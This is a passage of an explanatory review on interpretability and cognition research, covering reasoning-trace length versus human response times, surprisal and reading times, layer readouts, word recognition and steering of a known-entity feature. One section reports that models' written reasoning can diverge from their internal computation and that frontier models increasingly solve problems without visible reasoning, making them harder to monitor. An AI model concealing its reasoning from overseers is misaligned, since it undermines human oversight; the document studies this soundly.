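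Davidson's experiment is better suited to the question because it sets the difficulty in advance, on a task with no correct answer. The posts are similar in length. A severe slur in only one of them can settle the choice, but when both contain the same kind of language, the choice has to rest on something else, such as the topic or the replies. People took about 31 per cent longer in these cases, and the six models wrote between 51 and 306 per cent more tokens. Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning also mentioned replies and like counts more often. The models are unlikely to have memorised a suitable length for these particular pairs, but, as Davidson admits, they may have learned a general tendency to write more about close comparisons.

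Models like DeepSeek-R1 learn partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and leaves the model free to find a length that works. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate traces written by a teacher model. If imitation were enough to produce the match with human times, distilled students should show it too. Hu and Wang describe an experiment by Yueqing Hu and other colleagues in which the mean correlation fell from 0.64 in the teachers to 0.34 in the students, although the students still wrote long traces. Students are usually smaller than their teachers, so lower ability may explain some of the drop. But the result suggests that imitation alone is a poor explanation for the teachers' correlation, though the students' 0.34 shows that they can learn part of the pattern by copying.

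### An effort setting that barely changed the effort

The gpt-oss models can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Hu and Wang used this setting to test whether the match with human response times depends on how much a model writes. More reasoning might improve the match, a medium amount might work best, or effort might make no difference.

Hu and Wang ran both gpt-oss models on six tasks at each reasoning-effort level. Within tasks, the correlations between token count and human response time ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and stayed almost the same across levels. They conclude that training determines how a model distributes its tokens over problems, and that the effort setting only limits the total.

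The effort setting had very little effect on trace length. On arithmetic, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low effort. The change was larger on logic and relational reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang explain in their methods that a stable correlation is uninformative if the manipulation fails to change the length. That happened on arithmetic, and it is hard to see how the failure can support a theory about training.

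The statistics are also inconclusive for the other tasks. Hu and Wang compared effort levels using 12 correlations at each level, one for every combination of model and task. The three Bayes factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, which means the data are about 2.4 times as probable if effort makes no difference as they are if it does. Hu and Wang treat any Bayes factor between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

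The same weakness affects Vankov and colleagues' experiment, which used one of the same models. If low, medium and high effort produce traces of nearly equal length on a task, stable accuracy across them shows little about whether the model needs its reasoning. The condition without a trace is much more informative on that question.

### Traces that don't match the computation

Another objection, from Yueqing Hu's letter, is that a trace may serve as scaffolding, meaning text that helps the model produce the next tokens without describing the computation that leads to the answer. Counting its tokens would then be a doubtful way to measure thought.

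Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues provide some support in *Performative Thinking?* (2025). They trained transformers from scratch on the written steps of A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, which makes it possible to check both the steps and the complexity of each problem. The length of the models' traces was only loosely related to complexity. However, these models learned from finished traces, and the distillation result suggests that trace length matches difficulty less closely in models trained this way than in models trained by reinforcement learning.

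In their reply, de Varda and colleagues argue that the length of a trace can be useful even if the trace isn't faithful. People also often give inaccurate accounts of how they solved a problem, but psychologists can still measure how long they took. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors and nonsensical passages even when the answer is right, and he thinks the real computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the network.

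The reply works for the computation a model spends, because even a nonsensical token takes a forward pass, but it works less well for the computation a problem requires. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, tracks what probes can read about the final answer while a model is still writing. The models include a later version of DeepSeek-R1. The trace often reads like deliberation when the internal state already points to an answer, particularly early in the reasoning on easier tasks. However, turning points such as "Wait" tend to occur in responses where the model is uncertain.

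On an easy question, then, the token count includes text written after the answer has become readable. This surplus would not affect the correlation with human response time if it were the same for every problem, but it could create or hide a correlation if it depends on the type of question. Researchers could check by counting tokens only until the answer becomes readable and comparing that count with human response times.

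### The same hard problems, different failures

Dujmović's letter argues that two systems can have correlated behaviour and work in entirely different ways, and compares a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel forty miles than ten, for instance, but we can't infer from this that they move by the same mechanism.

De Varda and colleagues accept that their correlations do not identify a shared algorithm. They defend the match at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns how a system should divide limited effort given the problems it faces. Adding three numbers takes more work than adding two for almost any system that adds step by step, so people and models could divide their effort similarly while using different algorithms. This position is reasonable, but it is more modest than the claim of a human-like approach to thinking that accompanied the original paper,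 and it does not establish how similar the division of effort is.

Han-yu Wang tested this by separating difficulty registration, or whether a system spends longer on harder problems, from how the system allocates effort once a problem has proved difficult. A correlation across problems mixes the two. For example, two systems may find the same puzzles hard, but one may give up early while the other continues without success.

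The test compares successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' reasoning traces were about 26 per cent longer when they failed. (These percentages are converted from Wang's log-scale coefficients of 0.241 and −0.234.) The number of edits people made to the grid accounts for roughly half of the human difference. Some people apparently gave up after a few edits, though others worked for a long time and still failed.

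Wang uses a formula from research on rational decisions to describe when it makes sense to continue. The value of one more unit of work is

E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ,

where sₜ is the state of the attempt after t units, V(sₜ) is the expected value of stopping there with the best answer so far, and κ is the cost of another unit. A person who sees no promising next step expects little improvement, so the cost outweighs it and stopping is sensible. A model may go on because its training treats another step as likely to help, or because training rewarded long responses for other reasons. Failed ARC traces do contain more expressions of hesitation than successful ones of the same length.

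This comparison has important limits. The public data contain only one attempt per model and puzzle, so Wang compares models that failed a puzzle with different models that solved it. The human data do not identify individuals, and more conscientious people may both spend longer and succeed more often. On the intuitive task, the human and model differences have the same signs as on ARC, though the human difference is uncertain (p = 0.087). On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both groups when Wang analysed them separately. When Wang analysed them together on the puzzles they shared, successful attempts by models were shorter, but each model made only five to eight errors on those puzzles, too few to support a firm conclusion.

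DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong. The ARC result shows that response length can correlate positively with human time even when persistence relates to success differently in models and people. To test whether the extra persistence improves accuracy, Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same puzzle. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the later tokens contribute little.

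### Problems solved without written reasoning

A token count includes only what a model writes, so it misses any reasoning the model does without writing. Arthur cites work in which models did as well on some tasks with meaningless filler tokens as with written reasoning, and other work in which models reason through internal states without producing words. Vankov and colleagues similarly found that gpt-oss-120b solved most of the tasks about as well without a written reasoning trace.

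This has become more of a problem as models have improved. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A problem that takes people several minutes may therefore take a model no reasoning tokens. A count of zero has no logarithm, and if every problem in a task gets zero tokens, the correlation with human time is undefined. Researchers could restrict the comparison to problems that still produce a trace, but these would be the ones that are hard for a particular model, and the selection would change with every new model.

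Token counts are hard to compare between models for the same reason. Suppose an older model writes 600 tokens on a puzzle and a newer one writes 60. The newer model may need less computation, or it may do more of it within each forward pass, which the token count doesn't measure. Layer readouts might capture some of this computation, though so far they have only slightly improved predictions of human response times. The problem also affects studies that use token counts to measure bias or the extra effort of lying, because equal counts in two conditions may mean that both were equally difficult, or that the model did extra work in one without writing it down.

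## Common and rare words in reading times and across layers

People respond faster to common words than to rare ones, as the experiments with degraded print showed. They also spend less time looking at common words in ordinary reading. This frequency effect is among the most reliable results in research on reading. It complicates comparisons between sets of words that differ in meaning, because they usually differ in frequency too.

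Psychologists have several usual explanations for why people respond faster to common words. Each encounter with a word might make its entry in memory slightly easier to activate, so that a common word needs less evidence from the page. People might search memory in order of frequency and reach the common words first. Or recognition might be a kind of inference, in which a reader who has made out only part of a word favours the common candidate because it was more likely from the start. All of these explanations predict the basic effect, so it can't be used to choose between them.

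The last explanation is the easiest to connect with language models, because frequency is itself a probability. If p(word) is a word's share of all the words in a large body of text, then

unigram surprisal = −log₂ p(word).

"The" makes up roughly 4.5 per cent of English text, so its surprisal based on frequency alone is about 4.5 bits. A word that occurs once in a million words has a surprisal of about 20 bits. A language model instead uses p(word | context), which can be very different from the word's overall frequency. For example, "Presley" is rare, but almost certain after "Elvis". N-gram models fall between these extremes because they predict a word from only the last few words. A bigram model uses one preceding word and a trigram model uses two.

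Human reading times depend on both frequency and context. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) recounts a 2003 finding that people read a word faster if it often follows the word before it. Adding frequency to a regression that already includes a language model's surprisal also often improves predictions of reading time. This is odd if surprisal is supposed to cover everything that makes a word predictable.

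### Testing surprisal against reading times

Researchers test surprisal as Hu and colleagues tested their layer measures, by adding it to a baseline regression. Here the baseline predicts the time a person spends on each word from properties such as the word's length and its position in the sentence. With surprisal added, the regression is

log(reading time) = b₀ + b₁ · length + b₂ · position + … + b_S · surprisal.

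The researchers then compare how well the two fit,

ΔLL = LL(with surprisal) − LL(baseline),

where LL is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted regression gives to the observed times. A larger ΔLL means that surprisal contributes more beyond the baseline. Readers often slow down one or two words after a difficult one, so many versions also include the properties of the preceding words.

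Among earlier, smaller models, those that predicted text better usually also fitted reading times better. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the reverse in 17 newer models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used two data sets. In the first, 181 people read ten stories by pressing a key to reveal each word, a method called self-paced reading. In the second, an eye-tracker recorded ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both data sets, surprisal from the smallest model improved the regression's fit to reading times the most, and the improvement shrank as the models grew.

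The largest errors were on names, other nouns and adjectives. A person still needs time to read "Presley" after "Elvis", but a large model gives it very little surprisal, so the regression predicts too short a time. The regression predicts too long a time for words like "would" and "and", because its coefficient rises to compensate for the low surprisal of words like names. Suppose a name adds 50 milliseconds to reading time and a modal verb adds 20. A small model gives them 10 bits and 4 bits of surprisal, and a coefficient of 5 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. A large model gives the name only 5 bits and still gives the verb 4. The best single coefficient is now about 8 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 40 milliseconds for the name (10 too few) and 32 for the verb (12 too many).

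### Why larger models fit worse

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced larger models' poorer prediction of reading times to rare words. They added word frequency to the baseline and divided the words in each of four reading-time collections into five groups by frequency. In all four collections, the disadvantage of larger models was greatest for the rarest fifth of words.

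They also tracked the Pythia models through training, using copies that the developers had saved at many points and published. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens. In the first 256 steps, models of all sizes mainly learn to predict common tokens, and size makes little difference up to step 1,000. From step 2,000 onwards, the larger models predict rare words better. The fit to human reading times improves until about step 1,000 and then declines, most steeply for the larger models. By step 1,000, a model has read about two billion tokens. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) also found that most models fitted best after about that amount.

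To see how larger models predict rare words so well, Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal on rare words rose in every model, but more in the larger ones. Larger models therefore make more use of distant text, such as a name that appeared several sentences ago. People have seen far less text than these models and may not be able to use such clues quickly enough to affect reading.

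More recent work has confirmed the trend. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, cites an experiment in which the trend persisted after careful filtering of the training text. The experiment addresses the concern that large models may have memorised the test passages during training, a problem known as leakage.

Michaelov and Levy offer a different explanation, that n-gram statistics shape ordinary reading. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds and must start preparing that eye movement more than 100 milliseconds before it happens. This leaves little time to combine the word with all the preceding text, but perhaps enough to use the previous word or two. In a collection of 2,449 words, reading times correlated most strongly with unigram and bigram surprisal, and less with each longer n-gram.

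The two researchers then compared many saved copies of three model families. The closer a copy's surprisal was to bigram surprisal, the better it correlated with the time readers first spent on a word. Across two collections of reading times, the correlation between closeness to bigram surprisal and fit to reading times was 0.967 to 0.993. This result is less decisive than it looks, because both measures rise and fall during training, and any other property that peaks at the same point would give a similar correlation. The researchers also used plain correlations, which do not control for word length, and common words tend to be short.

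The n-gram explanation is compatible with the one based on rare words. A bigram model can't use a name from several sentences earlier, so it assigns high surprisal to the name when it appears again. A model that resembles a bigram model will make fewer of the accurate predictions that worsen the fit to reading times. The explanations differ on the cause in human readers, which could be limited experience with rare words or limited time to use context.

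### Faster measures and earlier layers

All these studies used the model's final output. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) computed surprisal at every layer of 21 models with the logit lens, and of 14 of them with the tuned lens as well. They compared the results with human self-paced reading times, gaze durations, data from the Maze task, and the N400. Gaze duration is the time from first looking at a word to leaving it. In the Maze task, a person chooses which of two words continues the sentence. The N400 is a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

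The table gives some of their results as ΔLL multiplied by 1,000, averaged over models. Values can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Text and human measure | Logit lens, first fifth of layers | Logit lens, last fifth | Tuned lens, first fifth | Tuned lens, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 7.11 | 16.88 | 6.32 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.63 | 31.81 | 9.70 | 39.63 |
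| UCL corpus, gaze duration | 22.62 | 5.02 | 16.28 | 5.57 |
| UCL corpus, N400 | 57.45 | 32.26 | 11.31 | 37.11 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 8.93 | 12.01 | 8.94 | 14.00 |

The first two rows are the most informative because people read the same stories in both. Early layers fit self-paced reading better and late layers fit the Maze times better, so the difference cannot come from the text. Across all the data, gaze duration and self-paced reading tended to match earlier layers than the Maze and the N400 did. However, for the N400 in the UCL corpus, which end of the network fits best depends on the lens. The pattern also did not extend to other measures, such as the time people spend rereading a word.

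Kuribayashi and colleagues argue that a large model contains layers that fit human reading times at least as well as a small model does. When they compared each model's best layer, larger models on average fitted as well as smaller ones or better. This comparison somewhat favours large models, since a network with 64 layers has more chances to produce a good one than a network with 12. To address this, they show that for several sets of reading times, typically about 80 per cent of a large model's internal layers beat the best final layer in its family. In a test with 13 languages, however, larger models still did worse in several.

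Context is a simpler explanation for the result than a match between early layers and early moments in the brain. Surprisal from early layers resembles bigram surprisal, and the resemblance fades steadily with depth. Someone who presses a key to see the next word can do so with little context, whereas the Maze requires readers to check which word fits the sentence. The Maze is also slower, so the data cannot separate the effects of time and context. The early layers reduced errors mainly on long and rare words, as one would expect if these layers lack the distant context that larger models use.

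A recent brain recording shows a similar division. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, recorded one person reading for about 51 hours and trained a program to match each half-second of brain activity to a layer of Llama 3.1. The program identified individual words best from the first one or two layers, while information about the surrounding passage increased with depth. This is only weak support because the study had a single reader. It also concerns the word being read, whereas surprisal concerns the prediction of that word.

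### The commonest tokens in the first layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about early layers, proposing that language models "guess" common words first and refine the guess as context builds up. They gave four models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and used the tuned lens to record the top-ranked next token at each layer.

They sorted each model's vocabulary into four buckets by frequency. The ten most common tokens make up about 23 to 25 per cent of the text, the next 90 make up 16 to 20 per cent, the next 900 make up 16 to 21 per cent, and the rest make up 35 to 40 per cent. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens accounted for more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer and about a third at the output.

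Most of these early candidates differ from the model's final prediction. This is true of about 80 per cent of first-layer candidates that are among the ten most common tokens, and of nearly all those outside the thousand most common.

Gupta and colleagues also sorted the final predictions by part of speech. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. Factual answers reached the top rank at later layers than determiners did, and tokens at the start of an answer reached it later than tokens at the end. For three-token answers like "New York City" in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

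### Whether the model or the lens makes the guess

In the tuned lens, the trained correction for each layer consists of a matrix and a constant. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, introduced the method and trained it to match the model's final output as closely as possible. In symbols, training minimises the average of

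KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q_ℓ(v)],

where p(v) is the final probability of token v and q_ℓ(v) is the probability that the lens reads from layer ℓ. The sum is zero when the two distributions are the same.

If a layer contains no information about the next token, the lens must give the same distribution in every context. The distribution that minimises the average loss is the average of the model's final outputs. This is close to the token frequencies in the text, so the top-ranked token is always a very common one.

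Suppose the model's final output gives "the" a probability of 90 per cent in one of ten contexts and zero in the other nine. The average is 9 per cent, and if no other token has a higher average, the uninformed lens ranks "the" first in all ten contexts. A researcher would find that every early candidate is a common word and that 90 per cent of them change by the last layer. But the common word comes from the training of the lens, not from a guess by the model.

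Gupta and colleagues tested for this problem. In one control, they compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability at the output. The two matched, which rules out a lens that gives common words too much probability overall, but does not rule out the fallback. In the ten contexts above, the average probability of "the" is 9 per cent both under the uninformed lens and at the output, so that lens would pass this control. Belrose and colleagues call a readout "unbiased" when these averages match, but a readout can be unbiased in this sense without containing any information about the context.

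In a more convincing control, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss. "The" remained the second most frequent top-ranked token in the early layers. If they scaled down the token's own term in the sum, as their description suggests, an uninformed lens would have given "the" about a thousandth of its normal share, and "the" would have dropped far down the ranking. The result is therefore evidence that the early state favours "the". But the other common tokens kept their usual weight, and a lens that learns to raise "of" and "and" may also raise "the" if the model stores common tokens in a similar way.

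They also argue that a fault in the lens should appear at every layer, since all the lenses are trained the same way, but common words dominate only in the early layers. This doesn't follow, because the lens defaults to common words only when it has little other information, and early layers have the least information about the next token.

With the logit lens, by contrast, most candidates in early layers come from outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues regard the logit lens as unreliable in these layers, with good reason, since Belrose and colleagues found that in some models it mostly returns the token the model has just read. Still, the finding that common words dominate early layers depends on one kind of readout.

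### What the other tests establish

Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to test part of the proposal without a lens. They copied the internal state of a model judging whether a review was positive or negative into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. The switch happened at roughly the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, except in Llama 3 8B. There the lens showed a later transition, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked highly.

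The experiment supports the claim that the model first finds the possible answers and then chooses one. It does not test whether the first layer proposes common words, because it does not vary word frequency.

The early-exit test does concern common words, but it reads the early prediction with the same tuned lens. At layer 10, this prediction matched the final one almost twice as often for determiners, prepositions and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. A lens that returned "the" in every context would produce a similar advantage, because it would match many determiners and no nouns. The result shows how often an engineer could stop early and get the same token, but it can't confirm that the model finished processing determiners sooner.

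The most relevant causal evidence comes from Belrose and colleagues, who found the directions in a layer's state that most affect the lens, erased each one, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of a 24-layer Pythia model, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. In a separate experiment on a smaller Pythia model, changes in the lens and in the output agreed better at later layers than at earlier ones. Causal support for the lens is therefore weakest at the early layers, where Gupta and colleagues rely on it most. One could test their claim directly by erasing the direction that makes the first-layer readout favour "the" and checking whether the model then predicts "the" less often.

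The way the models are trained is another reason for caution. Gupta and colleagues suggest that guessing common words emerges from the pressure to predict text well. But ordinary training scores only the final output, so it doesn't reward the first layer for holding a sensible prediction, whereas the lens is trained to produce one at every layer.

Some of the frequency effect in early layers can be measured without a tuned lens. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured how unusual each token's internal state was compared with other states at the same layer. In three older models, rare tokens had unusual states in the lower layers, and the relationship weakened towards the top layers. The measure concerns the token the model is reading, so the result shows that early states reflect frequency, but not that they contain a prediction of the next token.

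Early layers probably contain little readable information about the next token beyond which tokens are common in general and which often follow the last word. The first-layer candidates do carry some information, since nearly a quarter of them in Pythia-6.9B come from outside the top ten, and a constant readout could not vary like that. It is still unknown whether the model uses them as provisional answers.

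### Learning time and circuits

Frequency also affects when a model learns a token. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens in their contexts through more than a hundred training runs. The surprisal of a token typically stays high for a while, drops over a short period and then levels off. They describe this with the curve

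loss(t) ≈ L_after + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))],

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, L_after is the final level, Δ is the size of the drop and λ is its steepness. The learning time τ is the middle of the drop. Wang and colleagues report that learning times are consistent with token frequency, as one would expect from the Pythia models, which learned common tokens first.

Questions that a Pythia model learned late in training also tended to settle at later layers. For each question in 11 multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues recorded the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing and the finished model's settling depth. The rank correlation between the two was positive on every task, ranging from 0.156 to 0.660. A late settling depth might therefore reflect a lack of practice with the material, even when the question is no harder to reason about.

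Even if a model's internals differ between rare and common words, it may process both by the same method. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues examined this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) using circuit discovery, which removes connections from a model until only those needed for a task remain. The task was to copy from an earlier sequence. After A B C D, some unrelated words, and A B C again, the model should predict D. They ran the search three times on each of five Pythia models for each of five word sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which gave 75 circuits.

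The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found with words from one band also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one band gave different circuits that performed the same task. The method did detect separate mechanisms in small models that Bayat Makou and colleagues had trained to follow two different rules. Their tests could still miss very small effects, or differences within a component.

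### Matching words before comparing them

Researchers need to control for word frequency before they can study the effect of any other property of words. For example, if names of tools are ten times rarer than names of animals, frequency alone predicts that they will have log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, more surprisal when the context gives no help. A measured difference of 3 bits would therefore not by itself show that models process tools differently. Frequency can also affect settling depth, because a tuned lens can give the more common answer a higher probability in early layers whatever the question.

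Bayat Makou and colleagues matched their common and rare words carefully. They counted tokens in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and kept only whole words in plain Latin letters. Rare words are more often long or capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase words and gave each frequency band the same distribution of word lengths. This left 703 words in each of four bands. A fifth band of very rare words had only 97 lowercase words, too few to match, so they analysed it separately.

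Counts from the model's own training text are the best measure of word frequency, because a word can be rare in human speech and common on the web. If the training data is secret, researchers have to use another large collection of text instead. They should also compare common and rare words with the same number of tokens, since rare words are often split into several.

Matching single words is not enough when the context differs between conditions. Two words can be equally common overall while one of them follows the preceding word far more often, and bigrams affect both human reading times and early layers. Using the same target in both conditions, as in the NURSE and DOCTOR experiment, removes differences in the target's own frequency, but the primes still need matching. For layer readouts, researchers can also subtract what the lens favours in general:

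adjusted score(v) = log q_ℓ(v | context) − log q̄_ℓ(v),

where q̄_ℓ(v) is the token's average probability at that layer over many unrelated contexts. A common word then gets a high score only if this particular context has raised it. Hu and colleagues' control with "The capital" and no state named has a similar purpose.

If matching is impossible, researchers can add frequency to the regression as a predictor, but this works only if the regression has the right form. Rare items don't always show a weaker effect. For example, rarer sentence structures tend to prime more strongly, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect.

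## Telling words from non-words, and known names from unknown ones

In lexical decision, people have to tell words, even rare ones that are hard to predict, from non-words like MARB. Researchers can test a language model on this task by comparing the probability of a word with that of a matched non-word, asking the model in a prompt whether a string is a word, or looking for the distinction in its internal state.

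### "Sending" against "monding"

In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) compared the probabilities that language models assign to words and non-words. A program made one non-word for each of 1,000 common and 1,000 rare words. For example, it turned "sending" into "monding", which has the same length and a plausible spelling. The model received a single space as context and was scored as correct if the real word had lower surprisal (higher probability) than the non-word.

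When a model chooses between a word and a non-word by picking the one with lower total surprisal, the result can depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose the tokeniser has a single token for "sending" but splits "monding" into "mond" and "ing". An untrained model that gives all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability assigns each one about 15.6 bits of surprisal. "Sending" then has 15.6 bits and "monding" has 31.2, so the model picks the real word even though it has learned nothing about English. The difference comes from the tokeniser, which has a token for "sending" because the string is common.

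Averaging surprisal over tokens removes the advantage of strings with fewer tokens, but it can also hide a real difference. In an invented example, "sending" is one token with a surprisal of 16 bits, while the non-word "monding" is split into "mond" (20 bits) and "ing" (4 bits). The total for "monding" is 24 bits, so "sending" is correctly ranked as more probable. But "monding" averages only 12 bits per token, which reverses the ranking. A model that reads single characters avoids the problem here because both strings have seven letters, so dividing by seven doesn't change which is more probable.

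Bunzeck and Zarrieß averaged over tokens. They compared subword models, which read pieces of words, with character models, and also tested the words and non-words in sentences. The table gives some of their accuracies in per cent, and guessing would score 50. They themselves trained the Llama models on 10 million words.

| Model | Common words, no context | Rare words, no context | Common words, fitting sentence | Common words, random sentence |
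|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters (subword) | 66.6 | 62.5 | 90.5 | 71.4 |
| Pythia, 1 billion (subword) | 87.5 | 83.2 | 97.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama, 30 million (subword) | 83.6 | 68.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama, 22 million (character) | 99.0 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 99.0 |

The smallest character model, with half a million parameters, scored 97.6 per cent on common words without context, while the largest Pythia model, trained on far more text, scored 87.8 per cent. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that subword models have difficulty learning words and that measuring surprisal in ordinary sentences hides this. A model can assign a higher probability to "sending" than to a non-word because "sending" suits the sentence, whether or not the model can generally tell words from non-words.

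Averaging may explain part of the gap. A subword GPT-2 model scored 79.1 per cent on rare words but only 35.6 per cent on common ones, well below chance. One would expect this if most of the common words had their own tokens while the rare words were split much like the non-words. The other subword models did better on common words, so averaging cannot explain the whole gap. Testing pairs with equal numbers of tokens would show how much of it remains.

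Early surprisal researchers could avoid such problems because they trained their own models and chose the units. Most researchers now use models with a fixed tokeniser. If retraining is impossible, *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) recommends converting the model's predictions to the units the research question calls for.

### Asking for a yes or no

Yes/no vocabulary tests for people include invented words such as "plound", so that nobody can score well by ticking every item. *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) proposed such tests for language models, partly because a program can generate and run them. *Around the world in 60 words* (2023) describes an early version in which GPT-3 was prompted to decide whether each item was "a real or fake word" in a given language.

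Prompted models can do very well on related tasks. In *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini detected neologisms (newly coined words) with 98.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for the people in the original study. As expected, its response times were uninformative.

Accuracy on a yes/no test also depends on how readily the model says yes. Psychologists separate this tendency from the ability to tell the items apart with signal detection theory. If H is the share of real words that get a "yes" and F is the share of non-words that do,

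sensitivity = z(H) − z(F),

bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one prompt gives H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, and a different wording gives H = 0.98 and F = 0.30. With equal numbers of words and non-words, accuracy falls from 90 to 84 per cent, but sensitivity is about 2.6 both times. The new wording has only made the model readier to say yes.

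### Word status in the internal state

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the distinction between words and non-words inside Llama 2 7B. They avoided unequal token counts by building the non-words from pieces of real words. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and shuffled the tokens between words, keeping each token in its usual position, so the "ing" of "directing" stayed at the end. They then recorded the model's internal state at the last token of every string. A probe labelled each new state as coming from a word or a non-word according to the four most similar states among its labelled examples.

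The probe's accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent at layer 13 of 32.

The probe might have picked up only that some tokens often occur together. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where accuracy reached only 61 per cent. They conclude that the distinction depends on a whole word being present. But the last token of a shuffled string is usually also an unlikely continuation, and the probe might be able to tell words from non-words by a trace of that improbability in the model's internal state. The pattern was similar with more natural-looking non-words, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

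Recovering a word's identity is a harder test. Kaplan and colleagues artificially split single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the model's internal state at the last piece with the vectors it uses for input tokens. Around layer 15, the closest vector belonged to the original word more than 80 per cent of the time. With typos instead of artificial splits, the figure was about 40 per cent.

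Words without a token of their own have no such vector, so the researchers copied the state at each word's last token into a word-repetition prompt. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in up to 64 per cent of cases. It could not recover 22.6 per cent of the words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues take the successes as evidence of an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. Non-words would be a useful control. If the model could repeat "monding" from a single vector just as well, the vector might hold a sequence of tokens rather than a stored word.

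Later work suggests that a model assembles words before these tests can easily detect them. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, swapped internal states between matched inputs and found that Llama 2 7B joins English word pieces in layer 1, where attention brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one and the rest of the layer combines the pieces. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models also rebuild many words from text split into single characters.

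However, the boundary between words and non-words is blurry. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word before the whole word, so the inner lexicon also contains units that are not words.

### Known and unknown names

The same contrast also matters in practice for names, because a model asked about a person who does not exist can decline or invent an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got none right.

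To find the distinction inside the model, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate an internal state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼ dⱼ,

where b is a constant, dⱼ is a direction, usually called a feature, and aⱼ is its activation, which is zero for most features at any one time. For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues subtracted the share of unknown entities that activate it from the share of known entities that do, and the reverse to find features for unknown entities. They selected the features that separated the groups well even for the entity type on which they did worst.

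One feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguish the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers.

The researchers then added a feature to the internal state while the model read a question, which is called steering:

x_new = x + α d.

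The researchers added each feature at a strength α of about twice the usual length of the whole state vector. With the unknown-entity feature added, the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they altered the model's weights so that nothing could write to this feature's direction, it declined far less often. Adding the known-entity feature had a weaker effect overall, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but made up an answer when this feature was added.

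Steering with the unknown-entity feature also changed how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads in later layers normally collect information from the name's position, and steering made them attend to it less.

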